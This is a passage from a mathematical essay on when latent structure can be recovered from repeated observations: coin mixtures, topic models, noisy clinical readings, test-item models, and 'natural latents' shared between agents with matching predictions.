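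More tosses per coin help, but Rabani and colleagues prove that for any fixed multiple of 2K − 1 tosses, there are bags of K types, with biases spaced on the order of 1/K apart, that no method can recover accurately without a number of coins exponential in K. They put all the biases in a short interval next to zero. The bags have the same first 2K − 2 moments, and their later moments are nearly equal because they are averages of high powers of small numbers. The same lower bound applies to topics, since a coin is a topic with a vocabulary of two words.

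The problem becomes easy again when each group has enough observations to identify its type. With on the order of K² log K tosses, a coin's fraction of heads is accurate enough to separate biases about 1/K apart. Rabani and colleagues calculate that on the order of K³ coins then suffice.

Assumptions about the topics can also avoid the need for exponentially many documents. Several algorithms from around 2012 need only documents of fixed length and a number of documents polynomial in K, but they require linearly independent topics or anchor words. Rabani and colleagues note that these algorithms fail when the topics all lie on a line, and their lower bound implies that no algorithm can succeed on arbitrary topics with so little data.

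### Recovering the types

For coins, a method that Gaspard de Prony published in 1795 computes the types from the first 2K − 1 moments. Take the bag with moments 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185. The two unknown biases are the roots of some polynomial p² + bp + c. That polynomial is zero for every coin in the bag, so its average over the coins is zero, and so is the average of p times the polynomial:

$$0.29+0.5\,b+c=0,\qquad 0.185+0.29\,b+0.5\,c=0.$$

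The solution is b = −1 and c = 0.21, and the roots of p² − p + 0.21 are 0.3 and 0.7. The first moment then gives equal shares.

Replacing 0.185 with 0.173 in the second equation changes the answer to 0.1 and 0.6, with shares of one fifth and four fifths. So an error of 0.012 in one moment is enough to mistake one bag for the other, and this sensitivity increases greatly as K grows.

Rabani and colleagues extend a method of this kind to topics. Documents of one word give the average word frequencies, and documents of two words show approximately which directions the topics vary in. Projecting the topics onto a line in any of those directions gives a coin problem, which requires documents of 2K − 1 words. The number of these longer documents needed does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, so most documents in the collection can have only one or two words. They prove that the number of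 longer documents sufficient for an error of ε is about K/ε to a power proportional to K².

Li, Rabani and colleagues later reduced the exponent in the number of coins to a multiple of K, which the lower bound shows is the right order, but their computation took longer than exponential time in K. Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2020), in *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models*, show that Prony's method needs only slightly more than K² arithmetic steps after the tosses. The number of coins it needs grows as the inverse of the smallest gap between biases, raised to a power proportional to K. This bound becomes useless as two types' biases converge or one type's share approaches zero.

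*Efficient Algorithms for Sparse Moment Problems without Separation* (Fan and Li, 2023) removes that restriction. When two biases nearly coincide, sampling errors can drastically change the polynomial's coefficients. Fan and Li show that a modified version of Prony's method can return a bag close to the true one in Wasserstein distance even when it gets the coefficients badly wrong. This is possible because confusing two almost identical types, or missing a very rare one, hardly affects that distance. Their method takes on the order of K² steps, so computation is no longer the obstacle for coins, though the number of coins needed still is.

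### Shares and components improve at different rates

Suppose the types are few and well separated, and the collection is already large enough to show them clearly. Wei and Nguyen ask how fast the estimates improve from there. They assume that K is known and that the components belong to a family with finitely many parameters, such as coins with unknown biases. Up to logarithmic factors, the errors shrink as

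$$\text{shares: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}},\qquad\text{components: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{MN}}.$$

If we draw 1,000 coins from the bag with biases 0.3 and 0.7 and toss each one 100 times, we can tell almost every coin's type. The estimated share of each type has a standard error of 0.016, because we have drawn only 1,000 coins. Each estimated bias has a standard error of 0.002, because we estimate it from about 50,000 tosses. With 400 tosses per coin, the standard error of the biases halves, but that of the shares stays at 0.016.

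Longer documents can make the description of each topic as precise as we like, but only more documents can improve the estimate of how common each topic is. The same limit applies to tossing a single coin forever, which can't show how common its bias is among other coins.

For the rates to hold, Wei and Nguyen require the group length N to be large enough that G is identifiable and that small changes in the parameters produce proportionate changes in the distribution of the data. If the second condition fails, estimates can converge more slowly even though G is identifiable. When the components come from a more restricted family, both conditions can hold with N well below 2K − 1.

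Wei and Nguyen's 1/√M error rates are compatible with needing an exponential number of documents because they apply to one fixed G, and the constant in front of them depends on G. That constant can be huge when some types nearly coincide. When the guarantee has to cover every G with at most K types, Nguyen and Wei give a rate of M^(−1/(4K − 2)). Halving the error takes about four times as many groups for a fixed G. In the worst case, it takes 64 times as many for two types and about 275 billion times as many for ten.

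### What it means to know K

The theorem about 2K − 1 observations assumes that the number of types is known. For coins, this assumption can't be tested with 2K − 1 tosses per coin, because some bag with K or fewer types always gives the same distribution of results as the real bag. Someone who assumes two types and tosses each coin three times will therefore always find two types that fit, up to sampling error. Suppose 1/8 of the coins have bias 0.1, 3/4 have bias 0.5 and 1/8 have bias 0.9. They will report two types with biases of about 0.3 and 0.7, and tossing more coins three times each will make them more confident in those biases without revealing the mistake.

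One more toss makes the assumption testable. Gordon and colleagues arrange the moments up to the 2Kth in a square matrix,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&m_1&\cdots&m_K\\ m_1&m_2&\cdots&m_{K+1}\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\ m_K&m_{K+1}&\cdots&m_{2K}\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero if and only if the bag has at most K types. With K = 2 and four tosses, the determinant is exactly zero for the biases 0.3 and 0.7, and about 0.0002 for the three kinds of coin. Telling these two bags apart at two standard errors takes about 700 coins.

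With finite data, a determinant clearly above zero shows that there are more than K types, but one close to zero doesn't rule out more, because an extra type may be very rare or very similar to another. If one document in a million is about an eleventh topic, a collection of 10,000 documents will probably contain none about it.

So K usually has to come partly from outside the data. A geneticist may know how many variants of a gene exist, and someone who sorted the coins into the bag knows how many kinds there were. Newspaper topics may have no such number, since football can count as one topic or be split by league. An analyst can set K high to be safe, but assuming too many types makes the estimates improve more slowly as data are added.

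## Repeated measurements blurred by noise

Suppose a clinic takes one blood-pressure reading from each of M people. Each reading is the person's true pressure plus a random error. The errors are Gaussian with a known standard deviation, which we take as the unit of measurement. The latent variable is a person's true pressure, and G is its distribution across people.

The readings are more spread out than the true values, so a histogram of them exaggerates how many people have very high or very low pressure. To recover G, the clinic has to undo the blurring, a process statisticians call deconvolution.

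### Detail that noise hides

A distribution can be built up from waves of different lengths, with the short waves supplying the fine detail. Suppose the true pressures are spread evenly over a wide range, except that their density rises and falls in a wave of length L and drops to zero at each trough. Gaussian noise leaves the length of the wave unchanged but multiplies its height by

$$e^{-2\pi^2/L^2}.$$

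This factor is 0.29 for a wave of length 4, 0.007 for length 2 and 0.000000003 for length 1. Because it is never zero, the exact distribution of readings still contains every wave in G, and dividing each wave by its factor recovers G. So if the noise is known, one reading per person makes G identifiable among all possible distributions of true values.

With a finite sample, dividing by a tiny factor also magnifies the sampling error. The table shows how many people are needed for the wave to reach two standard errors. The last column gives this number for Laplace noise with the same standard deviation as the Gaussian noise. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

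| Length of the wave | Wasserstein distance from an even spread | People, Gaussian noise | People, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 94 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 155,000 | 280 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1,100,000,000,000,000,000 | 3,400 |

When the noise is Gaussian and the true values lie within a bounded range, Nguyen and Wei give the best possible worst-case error as a multiple of 1/√(log M). Halving this error means quadrupling log M, which raises M to the fourth power, so a clinic with 1,000 patients would need a trillion.

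Laplace noise multiplies the height of a wave of length L by 1/(1 + 2π²/L²), so halving the length reduces the remaining height by at most a factor of four. Measuring the shorter wave equally well takes at most 16 times as many people, and the worst-case error falls as a power of the number of people, M. The loss of detail depends on how smooth the noise distribution is, rather than how heavy its tails are. Because the Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, it preserves much more of the fine detail than a smoother distribution would.

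Repeated readings help far more than extra people do. With Gaussian noise, the average of a person's N readings contains all their information about the true value, and its error has standard deviation 1/√N. Averaging four readings per person halves the noise, so a wave of length 1 becomes as easy to detect as a wave of length 2 is with single readings. To detect the wave of length 1, the clinic then needs 155,000 people instead of a billion billion.

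### Inverse bounds

These rates come from comparing two distances. If two populations have similar true values, their readings must have similar distributions, because moving everyone's true value slightly can't change the readings much. The clinic needs the reverse, a guarantee that populations with similar readings have similar true values. An inequality of this kind is an inverse bound. If P_G is the distribution of the data when the mixing measure is G, it has the form

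$$W(G,H)\le\Psi\big(\mathrm{TV}(P_G,P_H)\big),$$

where Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. Nguyen and Wei measure W here by a root-mean-square version of the Wasserstein distance.

An inverse bound implies that G is identifiable, because two mixing measures that produce the same data distribution must be equal. It also bounds the error in G in terms of the error in the estimated distribution of readings, whichever method produced the estimate.

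For Gaussian noise, Ψ(u) is proportional to 1/√(log(1/u)). Standard methods estimate the distribution of readings with an error of about 1/√M, apart from logarithmic factors, and substituting that for u gives the rate 1/√(log M). Reducing that error from one in a thousand to one in a trillion only halves the limit on the error in G. For Laplace noise, Ψ(u) is a power of u, so the limit on the error in G falls faster as the estimate of the distribution of readings improves.

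The bound is much better if G has a known, finite number of types. Near any fixed G of this kind, Ψ(u) is proportional to u, so the error in G falls as 1/√M even with one Gaussian reading per person. As with topics and coins, the constant factor can be very large when two types are nearly alike.

### Fitting too many types

Suppose that each type has its own unknown mean and variance, and that the clinic sets K too high as a precaution. There is only one type, with mean 0 and variance 1, but the clinic fits two. Two equally common types with means ε and −ε, both with variance 1 − ε², together have the same mean, variance and third moment as the true type. Their fourth moment differs by only 2ε⁴.

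With ε = 0.5, the two fictitious types are one standard deviation apart, but the total variation distance between their combined readings and the true ones is only about 0.01. That distance equals two standard errors after about 10,000 readings. With ε = 0.25, it takes about four million readings for the distance to equal two standard errors.

This is possible because of an identity for the Gaussian density f with mean μ and variance v:

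$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\mu^2}=2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}.$$

The density of normal noise satisfies the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a material. Spreading out the means slightly therefore has the same effect on the readings as raising the variance slightly, and lowering the variance in the fit can compensate for it. If the variance is known, it can't be adjusted this way, and spreading the means by ε changes the distribution of readings by an amount of order ε² instead of ε⁴.

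The sampling error in the distribution of readings is about 1/√M, so the data can't rule out a split with ε⁴ below roughly that size, or ε below about M^(−1/8). If one type is split into three, the difference can first appear in the sixth moment, which raises the limit on ε to about M^(−1/12). Nguyen and Wei report these rates for maximum likelihood, apart from logarithmic factors, when the means and variances are bounded and every fitted type has at least some fixed minimum share.

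| What the clinic fits | Error in G | Increase in M that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| The right number of types | M^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Too many types, variance known | M^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| One type too many, variances unknown | M^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Two types too many, variances unknown | M^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

With three or more extra types, the rate is M^(−1/14) or slower. Nguyen and Wei expect it to keep slowing as types are added, though nobody has proved this. For a fixed G, merging the extra types after the fit can restore a rate of about M^(−1/2), and so can estimating the number of types first when the variance is known.

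Two readings per person can rule out the fictitious split with far fewer people. If there is only one type, a person's two readings are independent. If there were two types with means ε and −ε, a person's two readings would share a mean and so have a correlation of ε². For ε = 0.5, that correlation would reach two standard errors with 64 people, whereas ruling out the split with one reading each would take about 10,000.

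Repeated readings can also help when the model has the correct number of types. For gamma distributions, Nguyen and Wei describe a similar identity linking two types with equal rate parameters and shape parameters that differ by exactly 1. In populations with such a pair, the error in G can shrink more slowly than the error in the distribution of readings, but taking two readings per group removes this problem.

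### Components of the wrong shape

Measurement errors are usually only approximately Gaussian. Suppose everyone has the same true pressure, but the errors have slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. A single Gaussian type then predicts too few extreme readings. Two Gaussian types with the same mean and different variances fit better, so once there are enough readings, the data will favor a second type that doesn't exist. The two-type fit is still inexact, so with even more readings a third type will improve it.

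Diana Cai, Trevor Campbell and Tamara Broderick proved in 2021 that, under mild conditions, if the assumed family of components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of types goes to zero as the data accumulate. The estimated number of types therefore keeps growing, even though the fitted distribution of readings can become extremely accurate.

One reading per person can't separate the shape of the errors from the variation between people. At one extreme, the readings could contain no error, and G would be the distribution of readings. If there is only one type of person, two readings per person are enough to show it, without any assumption about the errors. The chance that a person's reading falls in a given range is like a coin's bias. If that chance varied between people, whether the first reading fell in the range would be positively correlated with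 whether the second did. So if the two readings are independent, the chance is the same for everyone for every range, which means everyone's readings have the same distribution.

### Four readings per person

Newman extends this kind of guarantee to populations with many types or a continuous range of them. He allows competing mixtures to have any components, so the uniqueness of a k-rigid mixing measure doesn't depend on an assumed shape for the errors.

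He uses a condition called completeness, which means that weighted components in G, even with negative weights allowed, never cancel out in the distribution of a single reading unless all the weights are zero. For finitely many types, this is the same as linear independence. A true value plus Gaussian noise always satisfies it, because any nonzero weighting has a nonzero Fourier component, which the noise shrinks but can't remove.

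Newman proves that completeness makes G 4-rigid. To see why four readings are enough, choose a group B of people, such as those with a true pressure above some level. Completeness allows us to give a score to each possible reading so that a person's average score is 1 if they belong to B and 0 if they don't. (In general this is only possible approximately, which the full proof has to deal with.) Call the average score S. In the true population, S is 0 or 1 for everyone, so

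$$S^2(1-S)^2=S^2-2S^3+S^4=0.$$

As with the scores for words in a document, the average product of the scores of four readings from the same person equals the average of S⁴. A rival with the same distribution of four readings must therefore also have an average of zero for S²(1 − S)². Since a square can't be negative, S must be 0 or 1 for everyone in the rival population too. Newman shows that if this holds for every group B, the rival is the same mixing measure as G.

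So four readings per person determine the distribution of true pressures and the Gaussian shape of the errors, even if the clinic assumed neither. But G is still hard to estimate, because averaging four readings only halves the noise, and the worst-case error still falls as 1/√(log M).

### When three readings are enough

Three readings determine the average of S²(1 − S), which is also zero in the true population. But this expression is negative when S is above 1, so positive and negative values in a rival population might cancel. They do cancel for Newman's bag of two kinds of coin, which satisfies completeness but needs four tosses. With a score that averages 0 for one kind of coin and 1 for the other, S runs from −0.37 to 1.37 in the even spread that matches the bag on three tosses.

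Newman's second condition, localization, rules out this cancellation. It applies to any reweighting of the components whose weighted sum is nowhere negative and nowhere larger than what the people in B contribute to the distribution of a single reading. The strong form requires such a reweighting to give no weight to anyone outside B. The weak form requires only that the weights outside B add to zero. Either form makes G 3-rigid.

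For example, if a bus comes every y minutes and passengers arrive at random, their waits are spread evenly between 0 and y. Let B be the stops with a bus at least every ten minutes. These stops contribute no waits longer than ten minutes, so a reweighting whose contribution is nowhere larger than theirs can't produce any either. It therefore can't include stops with less frequent buses. Three waits per stop are enough to determine how bus frequencies vary.

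The same idea works for Gaussian readings with a random variance. Suppose the clinic tests its instruments on a quantity known to be zero. Each instrument has its own variance, and G is now the distribution of variances across instruments. Let B be the instruments with a variance below some limit. Their contribution to the distribution of readings falls off quickly far from zero. A larger variance would produce a heavier tail, which couldn't fit under that contribution, and smaller variances couldn't cancel the tail. So localization holds for any G, and three readings per instrument determine G against every rival.

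To see how three readings succeed where two fail, suppose half the instruments have standard deviation 1 and half have standard deviation 2. Any rival that matches the distribution of two readings must consist of instruments whose readings have a density of the form

$$S\times(\text{narrow Gaussian})+(1-S)\times(\text{wide Gaussian}).$$

S can't be above 1, because this density would then be negative far from zero, where the wide Gaussian dominates, but it can be negative, because the narrow density is never more than twice the wide one. Since S is at most 1, S²(1 − S) is never negative. If its average is zero, S must therefore be 0 or 1 for every instrument, which makes the rival identical to the truth.

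Two readings determine only the average of S(1 − S), which can be negative. Suppose S is 3/4 for four fifths of the instruments and −1/2 for the rest, weights that Newman uses in an example with uniform distributions. S(1 − S) is 3/16 for the first group and −3/4 for the second, so the average is zero. Two readings per instrument therefore have exactly the same distribution as in the true population, although none of the rival instruments has Gaussian errors. Readings from the second group have two peaks, at about ±1.6.

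With three readings, the chance that an odd number of them fall within 1.36 of zero is 0.569 for the true population and 0.544 for the rival. That gap equals two standard errors with about 1,600 instruments. Newman proves that two readings fail in this way whenever the variance can take more than one positive value.

His theorem also gives a test for Gaussian errors. David Freedman had proved that if rotations leave the joint distribution of readings from an infinite exchangeable sequence unchanged, however many readings are taken, the readings must be Gaussian with mean zero and a random variance. Newman shows that it is enough to check rotations of three readings, but not of two.

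Three observations also suffice for many other standard families with one unknown parameter, including gamma distributions with a fixed shape, Pareto distributions, and Poisson counts whose means have a known upper limit. For these families, two observations are enough only if every group has the same parameter.

Newman's three-observation theorem for standard families doesn't cover the original blood-pressure problem, where the true value varies and the noise is fixed. Four readings are guaranteed to be enough, but his criterion doesn't determine whether three are. If the true values have a Gaussian distribution, an earlier result that Newman cites shows that two readings are enough.

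### Questions of different difficulty

On a school test, the repeated measurements are a pupil's answers to N different questions. The questions vary in difficulty, so their properties have to be estimated along with the distribution of ability. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study the model

$$P(\text{pupil answers question } j \text{ correctly}\mid z)=f(\beta_j+\alpha_j\cdot z),$$

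where z is a list of d abilities, β_j is the easiness of the question, and α_j describes how strongly the answer depends on each ability. The function f converts the result into a probability. Given z, the answers are independent.

Analysts often assume that abilities have a Gaussian distribution, which can hide real features of the population, such as two distinct groups of pupils. Leaving the ability distribution G unrestricted avoids this assumption, but Cui and Xu prove that it makes exact identification impossible for almost every choice of question parameters. If G has a smooth, positive density, any sufficiently small change to the parameters can be offset by a change to G that leaves the distribution of answers exactly the same.

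The reason is that the answers impose only finitely many conditions on G. Ten questions have 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers. If we make one question slightly easier in the model, we have to adjust the density of ability to restore the probabilities of all these patterns. The adjustment must satisfy a finite set of linear equations, and a density has infinitely many values to adjust. If the change to the question is small enough, the adjusted density stays positive. In one of their examples, the adjustment changes a Gaussian density only for abilities between −1 and 1.

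Fixing the mean and variance of each ability, or any larger finite number of moments, doesn't help, because each moment adds only one equation. Cui and Xu also set aside the more familiar ambiguity that rotating the axes of ability and the α_j together never changes the predictions.

Even the number of abilities can be ambiguous. Suppose a test measures mathematical skill and, very faintly, reading skill. A model with only one ability and a slightly different ability distribution can give exactly the same distribution of answers, but only if the effect of reading skill is weak enough.

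Cui and Xu's remedy is to accept the ambiguity and limit its size. They compare all pairs of models that give the same distribution of answers. Apart from rotations, the question parameters in such a pair can differ by at most

$$C\,e^{-c(\log N)^2},$$

where C and c are positive constants. This shrinks faster than any power of N. The theorem requires that the question parameters are bounded, that the questions together provide information about every ability, and that extreme abilities are rare. It also requires a suitable f, such as the logistic function.

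The proof uses most of a pupil's answers to estimate their abilities and then examines a few remaining questions. More answers reduce the uncertainty in this estimate. Successive corrections for that uncertainty determine the parameters of the remaining questions more closely, but too many corrections make the approximation worse. The best number of corrections is proportional to log N, which is where the square of the logarithm comes from.

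The theorem doesn't give values for C and c, so a teacher can't use it to work out how many questions are enough. Cui and Xu's simulations suggest that few are needed when there is one ability. They multiplied every α_j by 1 + t and looked for a distribution of ability that would restore the original answers. With six questions, this was possible only for t up to about 10⁻³⁴. The ambiguity was larger with three abilities, but it also shrank quickly as they added questions.

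No realistic number of pupils could reveal a difference of 10⁻³⁴, so sampling error is a much bigger problem than this ambiguity. In the clinic with one reading per person, by contrast, G is exactly identifiable, but even a billion billion people may not be enough to see its fine detail.

For the test, the distribution of ability is less certain than the question parameters. Cui and Xu's limit on the distribution's ambiguity, measured by the Wasserstein distance, shrinks only as 1/√N, where N is the number of questions, so halving the limit takes four times as many questions. The same limit applies to averages of quantities that change smoothly with ability, such as the share of pupils who would answer a new question correctly. A school can therefore estimate that share accurately from a long test, even though many slightly different distributions fit the answers equally well.

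## Two agents who make the same predictions with different latent variables

Suppose a machine prints an endless string of reds and blues. Alice thinks it holds a coin whose bias someone drew uniformly between 0 and 1. Bob thinks it holds a Pólya urn that started with one red and one blue ball. The two models make the same predictions, but Alice's contains a fixed bias and Bob's contains a growing collection of balls.

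In 1975, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine discussed this problem for scientific theories in general. Two theories can agree on every possible observation and still describe the world in different terms, so it isn't obvious that a concept in one must have a counterpart in the other.

People do manage to translate, though. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that different neural networks converge on similar representations. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, without knowing what Bob's is.

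### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

Alice and Bob must first divide the data into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first 1,000 results and the next 1,000. They must also agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂.

A latent variable is a mediator if the parts are independent given that variable. In Alice's model, the bias is a mediator between the two batches. In Bob's model, the contents of the urn after the first batch are also a mediator, because the second batch depends on the first only through them. Each latent variable has to be a mediator only in the model of the agent who uses it.

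A redund is a variable that can be computed from any single part of the data. If the parts are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the color of the bicycle is roughly a redund.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give us almost no information about those in a distant chunk. They also expect natural latents in some Markov chains. If a chain conserves one quantity for a long time and loses all other information about its starting state, that quantity is a natural latent between the starting state and a much later one.

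### A mediator determines every redund

Let Λ be a mediator and R a redund, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given Λ, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Suppose R takes some value with probability q given Λ. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both take that value is q because they are equal, and q² because they are independent. So q = q², which means q is 0 or 1. Λ therefore determines R.

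In most real cases these conditions hold only approximately. The redundancy error H(R|X₁) is the average number of bits needed to specify R for someone who knows X₁. The mediation error I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other once Λ is known. The uncertainty about R that remains after learning Λ satisfies

$$H(R|\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)+H(R|X_1)+H(R|X_2).$$

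To see why, suppose we know Λ and then learn X₁. At most H(R|X₁) bits of uncertainty about R remain, so we need to bound how much learning X₁ reduced our uncertainty about R. The information X₁ gives about X₂ can account for at most the mediation error, and X₁ can add at most the H(R|X₂) bits that X₂ leaves uncertain.

### Bob may use half the data as his latent

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, so any mediator Bob uses determines it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other mediator gives Alice this guarantee.

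Bob could use X₁ as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. If Bob's latent must determine Alice's no matter which mediator he chooses, then X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore a redund, and since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent.

Bob's urn is a natural example of this choice. Its contents after 1,000 draws depend only on the number of reds in the first batch, so Bob has in effect used half the data as his latent. Alice's exact bias isn't a function of that number, so it can't be translated into Bob's latent.

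The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator. Any redund translates, including a constant, which would explain nothing about the data.

Every other mediator determines a natural latent, so a natural latent contains the least information of any mediator. It also determines every other redund, so it contains the most information of any redund. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept will carry over to later theories. A natural latent should carry over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and fully explains their dependence.

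### A majority in 1,000 tosses

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 tosses determines the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of coins are within 0.03 of fair. For those coins, the majority in the first batch is uncertain by up to one bit. The majorities in the two batches differ for about 1.8% of coins.

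The bias mediates exactly, so by the theorem it leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority. The first batch gives its own majority exactly, so the redundancy error only needs to be counted once, and 0.058 bits is also a valid bound. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. The contents of Bob's urn after the first batch determine the majority with no error.

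But the majority is a poor mediator. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will almost always both have a majority of heads, but their second batches will look very different. Someone who knows only the majority can therefore still learn a lot about the second batch from the first.

### How finely two batches can share a bias

A finer summary explains more but is harder to recover. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and our latent is the bin containing the first batch's fraction of heads. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information in total.

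| Number of bins | Bits in the latent | Bits the second batch leaves uncertain | Bits of dependence left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 0.03 |

With two bins, the latent is the majority. With a hundred bins, it explains nearly all of the dependence, but the second batch doesn't determine much of its detail. Each batch of N tosses determines the bias only to a precision of order 1/√N, so two batches can share it only to that precision. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* accordingly says that two batches of 1,000 rolls share a die's bias only "to reasonable precision".

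The table also shows why Bob's latent has to explain all of the dependence between the two batches. If his latent were only the majority, and the second batch depended directly on the first for the rest, the majority would leave about 2.3 of the 3.3 bits in Alice's ten-bin latent undetermined.

If the latent has only a few possible values, each batch can determine it almost perfectly. For a coin from the bag with biases 1/4 and 3/4, each of two batches of 100 tosses reveals which kind of coin it is with an error of less than a millionth of a bit. The kind of coin is also an exact mediator.

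These results depend on dividing the data into long batches. If each part were a single toss, one toss would have to reveal the latent. When a coin's bias is uniformly distributed, there is initially one bit of uncertainty about whether the coin favors heads. A single toss reduces this to 0.81 bits, while a batch of 1,000 tosses reduces it to 0.041 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a die. Treating each roll as a separate part gives a weaker kind of redundancy, since any 999 rolls yield nearly the same estimate of the die's bias. But the error bound in their result grows with the number of parts, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

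### Half a bit that more data cannot remove

The exact bias has infinitely many digits, so H(Λ|X₁) is infinite for any finite batch. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures the redundancy error more leniently, by how much X₂ would add to what X₁ reveals about Λ, so a latent can contain its own random noise without increasing this error. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* gives the matching guarantee that Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's together with noise that is independent of everything else.

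On this measure, the exact bias has an error of half a bit for each batch. Adding the second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the posterior and so narrows it by a factor of √2, or half a bit. The error stays at half a bit as the batches grow longer.

The two errors are tied together by an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda).$$

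Two batches of 1,000 tosses together contain about 4.9 bits of information about the bias, and the batches share 3.9 bits. The batches are independent given the bias, so the two redundancy errors add up to the difference, one bit.

The same post works out the whole trade-off for Gaussian data, using the example of two cameras that film one room from opposite corners. If the feeds have correlation ρ, the redundancy errors of any exact mediator add up to at least log₂(1 + ρ) bits. At ρ = 0.5, this minimum is 0.29 bits per feed, more than the 0.21 bits that the feeds share. The minimum approaches half a bit per feed as ρ approaches 1, but it is zero when the feeds are identical, because either feed can then serve as the latent. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors, and for nearly identical feeds the best compromise has errors of about a fifth of a bit each.

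Losing a fifth of a bit matters little if the feeds share twenty bits, so this limits exactness more than it hinders communication.

People usually want concepts without random noise in them, so it matters whether a good latent on the lenient measure implies a good one on the strict measure. Wentworth and Lorell thought in 2025 that they had proved that it does, with total errors at most nine times as large, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a computer-checked proof for any two observables with finitely many values, with a factor of 1,771. Commenters reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96, and showed that it can't be below about 1.95.

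For the coin, a factor of 96 is too large to be useful. The exact bias has a total error of one bit, so the theorem guarantees a noise-free latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but even a constant has a total error of 3.9 bits. The ten-bin latent has a total error of about 1.4 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts always agree on the value of some function and are otherwise independent, which is rare. In *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the copy. The two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is possible, so any function that Alice and Bob can both compute with certainty must be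 constant.

Approximation mostly repairs this example. Alice's bit mediates exactly, and Bob's observation leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

A natural latent, when one exists, depends on how the agents divide the data. Suppose two people each draw a coin from the bag of coins with biases 1/4 and 3/4 and toss it 200 times. If one part of the data is the first 100 tosses of each coin and the other is the last 100, the natural latent specifies which kind each coin is and contains two bits. If each part is instead all the tosses of one coin, the parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on the probability of every string of results but, because they divide the data differently, disagree about whether there is any dependence between the parts to explain.

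Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on a division into parts. They usually have in mind parts separated in space or time, which any two observers of a physical system could plausibly agree on. It is less clear that two readers would divide the contents of a book in the same way.

### Predictions that almost agree

The theorems also require Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that similar predictions do not guarantee similar natural latents. In the counterexample, a communication channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million more. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and the output is a copy of the input. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

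The million input bits are a natural latent in Alice's model, and a constant is a natural latent in Bob's, both with errors of about a billionth of a bit. The relative entropy between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, since that is roughly how much evidence it would take to change either person's mind. But the latents differ by a million bits, and a longer channel would increase that difference without affecting the relative entropy.

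Fifty bits is small only compared with a million. The total variation distance between the two sets of predictions is almost 1, because Alice expects the output to match the input and Bob does not. Using the channel once would almost certainly show which of them is right. The post raises the possibility that relative entropy is the wrong measure of closeness here, but cites its success in information theory and thermodynamics as a reason not to abandon it.

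Some readers doubted that the result is a problem. One noted that a little evidence should sometimes change concepts a lot, as when a short paper reports an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. Another reply was that a sensible agent would keep separate latents for the working channel and the broken one, along with a probability for each. That seems right for this example. Alice and Bob would then have the same concepts and disagree only about which concept applies. But an agent would have to recognize that its predictions mix two hypotheses, and the definition of a natural latent doesn't help with that.

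The post also suggests building a latent by resampling, which means drawing a fresh copy of each part of the data given the rest. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain about the data. But for any given value of the latent, Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what it implies. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound becomes looser with more parts.

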